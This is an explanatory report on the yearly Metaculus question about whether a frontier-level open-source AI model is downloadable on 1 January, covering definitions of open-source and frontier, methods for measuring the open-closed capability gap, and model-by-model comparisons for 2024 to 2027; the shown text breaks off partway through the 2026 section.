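# Will a frontier-level open-source AI model be available on 1 January? The yearly forecast question, the record so far and what decides the answer

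## The question and its terms

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (2023), by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, is a question on Metaculus, a website where users assign probabilities to future events and are scored on the outcomes. It opened on 10 October 2023 and had drawn 126 forecasters by November 2025. It asks whether anyone will be able to download an AI model at the leading edge on 1 January of a given year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their flagship models but don't let users download them. Other developers, such as Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Forecasters have to judge whether the published models keep up with the withheld ones.

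People want the forecast because a company cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If it only sells access, it can refuse a customer, patch a fault or switch the model off. Once it has put the weights online, it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Competition, access and misuse are all at stake. Amazon has just published its first open-weight model, and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays CNBC, ties the move to a contest with Chinese laboratories for developers. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, writes of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks in a statement on open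 weights that the programmer and blogger Willison quotes, and added that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on them. Open models well behind the best can still do harm, and the blog post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* argues that risks from open models are harder to mitigate even if those models lag.

### The results, and the missing rules

The question resolved No for 1 January 2024 and Yes for 1 January 2025. Metaculus annulled the 2026 item after the group closed on 21 October 2025, ten weeks before the date in question. There was also an item for 2028, which Metaculus at one point paired with a question on EU rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models) so that users could estimate how much one outcome would affect the other. The 2028 result is unclear because the stored copies of RyanBeck and colleagues' page from November 2025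 hide that year under "1 other". A natural guess is that Metaculus annulled this item too, since October 2025 was more than two years too early for a Yes or No.

Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* has no question for 1 January 2027, which is four weeks away. In December 2024, the series covered 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. Anyone who wants an answer for 2027 therefore has to set the rules and choose a judge.

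Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus, and they can choose "Ambiguous" or "Annulled" instead of Yes or No. They use "Ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear to settle the question. They use "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is flawed, because its text didn't cover what happened, an assumption behind it failed, or it had no workable way to resolve as No. Forecasts on an annulled question are not scored. The 2026 annulment is therefore no evidence either way about the models people could download that January.

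It is not known which of those faults the administrators found. In the stored copies, the heading "Resolution Criteria" has no text under it, and searches have found neither the criteria nor the moderators' reasons. This matters because, under Metaculus' policy, the written criteria override everything else on the page, including the background, and the site compares them to a legal contract. Without the criteria, the No and Yes resolutions can't be read as a trend. The title survives, but most of its words can mean several things.

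### Weights, and what a download permits

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by at each step. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. Nearly everything a developer pays for in training ends up in the weights, and an outsider who knows the architecture but lacks the weights cannot run the trained model.

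Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in the autumn of 2026, has a trillion parameters, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights, so at one byte each the file is about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone can download the model, but running it at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips, which few people have at home. Many companies, universities and governments have such servers, and many more rent them.

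Anyone with the file and the hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, inspect it, and share copies. They can also train it further on material they choose, which changes how it behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Mistral reports that the model it released refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three test sets, which it says is the best figure for any open model, but a new owner can train those refusals away. Mistral also warns that the download does not include the safeguards on its own servers, so a team that hosts the model has to build its own.

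Customers of a closed model, by contrast, depend on its developer's terms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to it and $40 per million received back. Anthropic has committed not to retire the model before 9 November 2027 but may do so after that, whereas a downloaded copy of Mistral Large 4 has no such date. Governments can also cut access. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the same Russian report links this to growing demand for European models beyond the reach of export controls.

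### Open-weight or open-source

Fable 5.2 is a current example of a closed model, and Mistral Large 4 is a current example of an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) adds two more open-weight models from this December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. "Open-source" is harder to define because it has a strict sense and a loose one, and the forecast can depend on which applies.

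The strict sense comes from the Open Source Initiative, the body that has long kept the definition of open-source software. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, all without asking. For that they need three things from the developer:

- the parameters;
- the complete code that trained and runs the system, including the code that filtered the data;
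- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Releasing only a model's weights does not meet this test. The Initiative applies the same requirements to the phrases "open source model" and "open source weights", so a developer cannot avoid them by using one of these narrower labels.

The definition requires developers to release the training data they may legally share and describe the rest. Some people object that without all the data, nobody can reproduce a model or fully audit it. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative replies that the law often forbids sharing the data, as with medical records, that people who modify a trained model do not usually start from the raw data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

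Even this more lenient rule excludes most of the models people call open. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, all research models, met it. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their licences. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) likewise calls Llama 2 "never open source". Sources also disagree about which models qualify. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts the BigScience project among the makers of "truly" open models, whereas the Initiative's volunteers thought that the project's model, BLOOM, would pass only if its licence changed. The Initiative declines to review individual systems, so it will not settle such cases.

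Apertus, a current Swiss model, comes close to being open source in the strict sense. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained it as a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Mozilla's analysts reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. On the strict reading, the answer to the yearly question is therefore an easy No, and it has little to do with how capable the downloadable models are.

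Forecasters probably use "open-source" loosely, to mean that people can download the model. The Initiative's definition was still a draft in July 2024, nine months after the Metaculus question opened. In another forecast question, which Mantic copies from the prediction market Manifold, "open-source" means available for download, and its author uses the term only because fewer people understand "open weight". The Yes for 2025 would also be very hard to explain under a strict reading, since no model on the Initiative's list of passes was anywhere near the best of its day. None of this proves what the lost criteria were.

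### What "frontier" can mean

In July 2024 Meta described Llama 3.1 as the "first frontier-level open source AI model". Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) compares that description with a threshold from the Center's own draft law, which put the frontier at 10^26 floating-point operations (the individual additions and multiplications performed in training). Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of that, so it fell short of the frontier by this measure despite Meta's description. Legislators can set a fixed threshold like this in advance, but it is a poor guide to which models are best at a later date, because training runs grow and developers with better methods get more out of each operation.

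Most people who use the word "frontier" are referring to capability, but they could mean either the single best model or the leading group. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, on 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four. On that ranking, the answer is No if "frontier" means the single best model, while Yes is arguable if it means the leading group, depending on where the group ends. FutureSearch states that no open-weight model has ever held first place outright on the broad composite indices, though its survey looks machine-written and so deserves some caution. If the claim is right, the Yes for 2025 cannot have rested on sole first place on such an index.

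A question can also require open models to do better than match closed ones. Four days after the Metaculus question opened, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, declared that open-source models would soon be "unbeatable". A Manifold question, of which Mantic keeps a copy, tested this claim at the end of 2025, with the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as judge. It would resolve Yes only if it was decisively clear that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. It resolved No, but open models could still have met a lower standard, such as parity.

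The choice of test also matters, because no model leads at everything and quite a few would count as frontier-level on a narrow enough test. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Mistral says that Large 4 came second only to Claude Opus 5.5 in one set of blind coding tests.

The question also needs a rule for which closed models count. Anthropic also has Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which it supplies only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers. The usual sense of "frontier", the highest capability of any released model on the date, includes Mythos, but a rule limited to models the general public can use would exclude it. Some people would count models that developers run internally and have not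 released. This makes some sense if the worry is about what AI can do at all, but outsiders could not then check the answer.

### A date instead of a deadline

Twelve days before the yearly question opened, Metaculus opened a similar-sounding one, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023). It would resolve Yes if a model at least as capable as the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 became widely available for download by 1 January 2025. It resolved Yes, as did Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4 before 2027?*, but neither result is much evidence about the yearly question.

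O(t) is the score of the best open-weight model released by date t, and C(t) is the score of the best closed one. The GPT-4 questions resolve Yes if O(t) reaches a constant, G, before the deadline. O never falls, because published weights stay published, so a Yes stays a Yes and a later deadline can only make a Yes more likely.

On a capability reading, the yearly question is whether O(T) ≥ C(T) − m on day T itself, where m is the shortfall that still counts as being at the frontier. It is zero if only a tie or better will do, and larger for those who mean the leading group. Both sides of the inequality change over time. An open-weight model might draw level in March and be well behind by December, which would settle whether it ever happens but would not count on 1 January. A forecaster can therefore coherently give a later year a lower probability than an earlier one. The items in a Metaculus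 group are also formally independent, so the Yes for 2025 did not commit forecasters to any answer for 2026.

Release dates also matter because the question is decided on a fixed day. Mozilla's chart of the leading models uses a separate colour for those whose developers have promised the weights but not yet released them, and a model still in that position on 1 January counts as closed. Closed developers can also release stronger models late in the year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026, so an open-weight model that would have matched the best closed model of October has to match these newer ones on 1 January.

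## How the distance between open and closed models is measured

People measure the distance between open and closed models in index points or in time, and they count the time in two ways. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty about how good the open models are, but much of it comes from people using "the gap" to mean different measurements.

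### Points and days

Let O(t) and C(t) again be the scores of the best open-weight model and the best closed model released by date t. The score gap is

G(t) = C(t) − O(t).

On a capability reading, the yearly question asks whether G on 1 January is no larger than m, the allowed shortfall.

To turn points into time, write T_C(s) for the day on which a closed model first scored s or better, and T_O(s) for the day on which an open-weight model first did. The release lag at score s is

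L(s) = T_O(s) − T_C(s),

and the snapshot lag on date t is

S(t) = t − T_C(O(t)).

The snapshot lag is the number of days since a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. It equals that open-weight model's release lag plus its age. According to Raschka's figures, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, so its release lag was 64 days. By 3 December the snapshot lag was 93 days, because Kimi was 29 days old and no better open-weight model had appeared.

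The snapshot lag grows by one day each day and falls only when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Closed releases don't affect it, so a forecaster who follows only the lag will miss them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scores 368 on the index Raschka uses, against Kimi's 337. Its release widened the score gap at once, while the snapshot lag went from 68 days to 69.

### Which date a lag belongs to

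OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 passed scores that o1-preview had been the first to pass. The release lag at those scores is 130 days, or 4.3 months, but it is unclear from the dates alone whether that was the gap in September 2024 or in January 2025.

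On the backward-looking reading, the lag belongs to January 2025, when the open model arrived, and measures how far back we have to go to find closed models that were only as good as the best open model at that time. On the forward-looking reading, it belongs to September 2024 and measures how long open models took to match what was then the best closed model.

A forecaster would usually prefer the forward-looking number, which is how long today's closed models will stay ahead. Nobody can measure it yet because the open models that will catch up with them don't exist. Estimating it only from the scores that open models have already matched gives a number that is too low. Suppose closed models passed ten difficult scores in the spring and open models have matched four of them by December. An average over those four leaves out the six that are taking longer. The backward-looking number avoids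 this bias because every lag it counts has ended, which also makes today's figure comparable with earlier ones. However, it is little help in judging whether the newest closed models have increased their lead.

The backward-looking reading can overstate how far an open model is behind the frontier. An open model often passes several scores at once, and closed models may have passed the low ones much earlier than the high ones. In one such analysis, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, accounts for a lag of about ten months because one particular score had gone unmatched for that long. The model as a whole was closer to the frontier than that.

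### Putting different tests on one scale

Measuring both lags requires a score that means the same thing for every model at every date, and no single benchmark provides one. Developers and evaluators run different tests on different models, and old tests stop being informative once most models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

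The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has an unknown capability k_m. Each benchmark b has an unknown difficulty d_b and a slope a_b, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected result is then

score of m on b ≈ σ(a_b × (k_m − d_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing all the known results.

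This works because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose model A took a mathematics test and a coding test, while model B took the coding test and a science test. The shared coding test places A and B relative to each other, and their other results then show how hard the mathematics and science tests are. A third model that took only those two tests can be placed on the same scale. A few hundred models provide many such links, but a model with too few results gets no score.

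The index's units have no natural meaning. In both tables that Epoch published with its estimates of the lag, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores exactly 130 and GPT-5's best result is exactly 150, so those two models evidently fix the scale. Other scores change when Epoch adds results and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 table, although the model had not changed. Scores for open and closed models are therefore comparable only within the same edition.

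Epoch also estimates how much chance could have affected each score. It randomly resamples the benchmark results with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, then refits the index. It repeats this many times, and the spread of a model's scores gives its confidence interval. The intervals are wide, often about ten points for the highest-scoring models.

### A worked example for 1 January 2026

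In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the best open-weight model available on 1 January 2026 was DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier. It scored 146.5 (interval 143.3 to 152.5). The next open-weight models were a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 145.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.6. The best closed model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 154.2 (interval 150.2 to 162.8), which was 7.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2.

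Epoch doesn't state the confidence level of the intervals in this table. The overlap between the two intervals, from 150.2 to 152.5, doesn't mean the models are equal. Both scores come from the same fit, so if the random draw leaves out a hard test, both may move in the same direction. The difference between them therefore varies less than either score alone.

To calculate the snapshot lag, we need the first closed model that scored 146.5 or above on the ECI. The table below lists the closed models that set a new high between March and December 2025.

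| Closed model | Released | ECI score | Interval | Days before 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 25 March 2025 | 145.1 | 142.0 to 152.3 | 282 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 | 260 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.1 | 144.6 to 155.8 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 | 147 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9 to 157.7 | 86 |
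| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 150.2 to 162.8 | 21 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just below DeepSeek-V3.2, and o3 scored above it. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the same day, 16 April 2025, and o4-mini also scored above DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.9, so the date is the same whichever of the two we pick. The snapshot lag from that date to 1 January 2026 is 260 days, or about 8.5 months. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 31 days old on 1 January, so the release lag was 229 days, or 7.5 months.

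The lag also depends on whether we count from a closed model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't let customers use it until April 2025. Counting from the announcement gives a lag of 377 days. Since closed developers can finish a model months before they sell it, every lag in this section is shorter than the lag behind what the closed laboratories had at the time.

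Epoch's own average for 1 January to 28 May 2026 is four months, less than half the 8.5 months calculated above. The difference has two causes.

Epoch's measure of the gap depends partly on how it treats ties. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It compares the two models in each of its random repetitions and treats the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. This standard is generous to open models. When Epoch instead requires the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average gap rises from four months to six.

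The table shows how much the rule can matter on a single day. If DeepSeek-V3.2 tied with o3 and o3-pro but not with GPT-5, its lag on 1 January was about five months. If it also tied with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better, the lag was about six weeks. We can't tell from the intervals which is right, because they don't show how often one model beat the other in the same repetition.

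The rest of the difference comes from the date. On 1 January a better open-weight model was almost four weeks away, and by 26 January the snapshot lag (on central estimates) had grown to 285 days. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. GPT-5 was the first closed model to score higher, so the lag fell to 173 days. Such jumps affect a question about a single day much more than a five-month average. The size of this drop was partly luck, since Kimi K2.5 beat o3-pro by less than a tenth of a point. If it had scored just below o3-pro, the lag would have been 231 days.

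### The published estimates

Epoch AI published an estimate of the gap in October 2025 and made another in May 2026. Between those dates, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another 2026 analysis examined 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them into an index, and Raschka used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

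| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and best overall model on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), rounded to 3 in the headline |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best overall model on the ECI, each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
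| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | First open and first closed model past each score | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

I don't think Epoch's two figures alone are enough to conclude that the gap is growing, although Epoch describes the newer one as slightly larger.

 

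In October 2025 Epoch averaged the time between the two curves over the range of scores, which gives an average release lag. In May 2026 it averaged over days, which gives a snapshot lag. The earlier window also covers almost three years, including periods when there was no gap. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was statistically level with the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The newer estimate of four months is well within the older interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

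Epoch estimated the average score gap at 8 points in May 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11, and at 7 points in October 2025, with an interval from 0 to 14. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The closed frontier rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month, and at that pace eight points take roughly seven months. This is longer than the four-month lag because ties shorten the lag but do not change the score gap.

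CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap would put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, at about the level of the best models of August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. CAISI's chart compares the best publicly released American models with the best Chinese ones, so it is not strictly a comparison of open and closed models, and some of Alibaba's strongest models are closed. The difference is probably small, because in the analysis of the 17 benchmarks, restricting the data to Chinese open models hardly changed the results for any date after July 2024.

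Raschka chose the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from version to version, so scores can't be compared reliably over time. For each major open-weight release, he measured the time since the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. As Ergo's figure shows, the lag of the best open model doesn't apply to open models in general. On 3 December the leading American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the leading Chinese one.

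Two of those models are also in Epoch's May 2026 table, where the same look-back gives different answers. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.9 on the ECI, above o1-preview's 136.0, so the first closed model to match it was the full o1 of December 2024, and the release lag is 34 days instead of 130. Llama 3.1 405B is 33 days behind instead of 71, and that whole difference comes from its lead of 0.14 points over GPT-4o, on a scale where the intervals are several points wide. Because closed models' scores rise in steps, a trivial change in an open model's score can change which closed model it is matched with, so a lag given to the day for a single model is much less precise than it looks.

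### Public and private tests

The analysis of 17 benchmarks measures the lag at a series of scores on each test, spaced five percentage points apart on most tests. The lag at 50%, for example, is the time between a closed model first passing that score and an open model doing so. This gave about 110 usable lags from nine public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets share no tests, so their agreement is better evidence of a widening gap than the agreement between Epoch's two averages.

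They differ on the size of the gap by a factor of almost two. The analysts suspect that developers of open models train towards the public tests, fail to remove the test questions from their training data, or both. Either would raise a model's public scores without making it equally good at new problems. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and similarly finds it plausible that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. It warns that its own estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

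The analysts guess that the gap on real work is wider than even the private tests show. Private tests still resemble the tasks that developers train on, and the large closed laboratories have more business customers, so they get more feedback from actual use. The analysts call this speculation, which seems right because none of their data measures performance on real work.

Private tests may also exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. An evaluator who wants to keep questions secret will not send them to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own servers. Evaluators often rent the open model from another company that promises to keep no data, and such companies sometimes run it with faults that lower its score a little. These faults are hard to detect. They affect only open models, mostly on private tests, so they would produce the same pattern that the analysts attribute to training towards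 the tests.

Several of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The questions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. If this exposure helped closed models, they passed the thresholds too early and the lag measured on private tests is too long. On the public tests, many scores come from the developers' own reports, including about 70% of those for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most of those for the general-knowledge test MMLU. The test settings also vary from one developer to the next.

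The private figure is probably closer to the true gap in capability, though hosting faults may explain part of the four-month difference. They would have to be both common and fairly serious to explain all of it. Rerunning the private tests on carefully checked servers would do much to settle the question. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the bottom of the private range, but it covers only one model, so it can't decide the matter.

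The dispute affects the yearly question because a judge who uses public indices will see a smaller gap than one who uses private tests. With a generous m, that difference could change the answer from No to Yes.

### Missing runs, ageing tests and luck

In October 2025 Epoch AI cautioned that the gap between open and closed models probably looked too large, because it had too few results to score new open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which it expected to improve on the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The later table only partly supports this. In it, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below that version of R1 at 142.2, and MiniMax-M2 still has no score. But the July 2025 version of Qwen3 scores 145.8, so a clearly better open model was available by October.

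The same thing happened in 2026, when Epoch's May table listed DeepSeek V4 Pro without a score. The average lag of four months therefore leaves out the model that CAISI tested. If V4 Pro is better than Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model with a score, the true lag for the last weeks of May was shorter than Epoch's figure. Missing closed models can make the measured lag too short. Epoch points out that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, and a model that outsiders can't test has no ECI score.

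Coverage is even thinner on some private tests. When the 17-benchmark analysis came out, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had tested no Chinese model newer than Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It put that model's limit at 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. METR's results therefore could not show whether Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro had shortened that lag.

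To try to account for untested models, the analysts kept a threshold only if the first open and first closed models to pass it would plausibly still have been first had the evaluators tested every major model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements. The analysts overruled it in some cases, always to include a result it had rejected. This is a reasonable way to work with patchy data, but the resulting figure relies more on judgement than it appears to.

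Filling in missing results from another evaluator is risky, because the same model can score differently in a different set-up. On ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 85% when the benchmark's organisers tested it and 79% when another evaluator did. That six-point difference is larger than the threshold on most of these tests, and mixing the two sets of results could make the measured lag months longer or shorter.

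Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU separated the models of 2023 well, but the best models now score so close to the top that a difference of a point or two means little. On a new and very hard test, closed models may have begun to score while open ones are still near zero. The full lag on such a test can't be measured yet, so an average of past lags leaves it out until an open model catches up. The lags for 2023 and 2026 therefore come from largely different tests, and some of the difference between them may be due to the change of tests. A linked scale such as the ECI reduces this problem if enough models have taken both the old tests and the new ones.

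Luck affects the measured lag because the lag is counted from the first closed model to pass a score, and that model often scored slightly above its true ability. A model whose true ability is one standard error below a threshold still has about a 16% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 29% if evaluators test two such open models, and 58% if they test five such closed models. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models will tend to pass thresholds a little too early, making the measured lag a little too long. The analysts acknowledge this bias but did not correct for it. They suggest that a statistical model like the one behind the ECI could be used to estimate its size.

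## What was available on each 1 January, 2024 to 2027

The table below gives the best open-weight model and the best closed model available on each 1 January. The first three rows take their scores, release dates and licence classes from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition of the ECI. That edition predates the models of late 2026, so the last row uses version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as reported in late November. Scores from the two indexes can't be converted into each other. Version 5 doesn't cover the earlier years because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models.

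| 1 January | Best open-weight model | Released | Licence | Score | Best closed model | Released | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | Unrestricted | 117.7 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.0 | 8.3 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | Restricted use | 133.1 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.8 | 9.7 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Unrestricted | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 7.7 |
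| 2027 (position in early December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Not in Epoch's edition | 47 (other index) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 65 (other index) | 18 (other index) |

The three ECI gaps are too similar to show a trend, given the width of the intervals around the scores. Open-weight and closed models both improved quickly. The best open-weight score rose by 15.4 points in 2024 and 13.3 in 2025, while the best closed score rose by 16.9 and 11.4.

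The gaps also don't match the results of the yearly question. Metaculus resolved it No for 2024, when the gap was 8.3 points, and Yes for 2025, when the gap was larger, at 9.7 points. The administrators therefore can't have been comparing models by their distance from the top closed model on this index or a similar one.

### 1 January 2024

On 1 January 2024, GPT-4 was more than nine months old, and no downloadable model was close to it. Mistral had released Mixtral 8x7B three weeks earlier. Meta's best open model, Llama 2, released in July 2023, scores 113.1, more than four points below Mixtral. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, scores 117.4, which is too close to Mixtral's score for their order to mean much.

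GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, which Epoch AI calls the longest lead of any model. The closed score in this row is uncertain because it depends on the version of GPT-4. The March 2023 version scores 126.0 and the June 2023 version 121.8. With the June version, the gap between the closed and open models is only four points.

However, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo that November, and the May 2026 edition has no score for it. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4 Turbo got 43% of the questions right, the June version of GPT-4 33%, Mixtral 29% and Llama 2 25%, which is what guessing would get. The true gap was therefore probably no smaller than the one in the table, which makes the No for that date easy to understand.

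Open-weight models caught up with GPT-4 during 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 122.7 in April, DeepSeek-V2 scored 124.4 in May, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.7 in June, a quarter of a point below the March 2023 GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 on 23 July with 129.1, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Qwen2-72B's shortfall is well inside the margin of error, so it would be about as defensible to count Qwen2-72B as the model that caught up and put the lag at a little under 15 months. Llama 3.1 405B was also close to the best closed model of the time, 0.9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0.

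### 1 January 2025

That near-parity was gone by 1 January 2025, because OpenAI had started to sell reasoning models. It released the full version of o1 on 17 December 2024, and DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December. V3 was clearly the best open-weight model on the ECI, ahead of Microsoft's Phi-4 (131.2), Qwen2.5-72B (129.4) and Llama 3.1 405B (129.1), but o1 scored almost ten points higher than V3.

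o1 was also well ahead on other measures. On GPQA Diamond, it beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model Epoch AI had tested by then, by 20 percentage points. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, it beat Phi-4 by 29 points. On an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists this lag as the longest on record.

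The question probably resolved Yes because the administrators thought of the frontier as a group of leading models, though this is only a guess. Excluding reasoning models, the best closed model with a 2024 release date in Epoch's table is the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 134.4. DeepSeek-V3 was 1.2 points behind it and ahead of that year's last versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2. Someone who thought of the frontier as the few best general chat models could fairly have included V3.

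A judge who counted unreleased models would have found it much easier to answer No, because OpenAI had already announced o3. The version OpenAI later sold scores 14 points above DeepSeek-V3, though it may have differed from the one announced.

On 20 January, DeepSeek published R1, its own reasoning model, under an unrestricted licence. R1 scores 139.9, which cut the gap to o1 from 9.7 points to 3.0. The gap stayed there until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. A Yes would have been much easier to defend if the question had asked about 1 February.

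### 1 January 2026

Neither the open-weight nor the closed models had a clear leader on this date. DeepSeek-V3.2, the July 2025 version of Qwen3, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 22 December, all score between 144.6 and 146.5. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score between 153.5 and 154.2. The gap between the two groups is therefore 7 to 10 points, whichever two models are compared. On the Artificial Analysis index as it stood that January, GLM-4.7 was the best open-weight model at 42, against 51 for GPT-5.2.

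Some people would have said that an open model had already caught up. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it published results that put the model ahead of GPT-5 on some tests. Mint's *What is Kimi AI?* repeats Moonshot's figures, in which Kimi scored 44.9% to GPT-5's 41.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, and 60.2% to 54.9% on BrowseComp, which tests web research. GPT-5 led on a competitive programming test, 87% to 83.1%.

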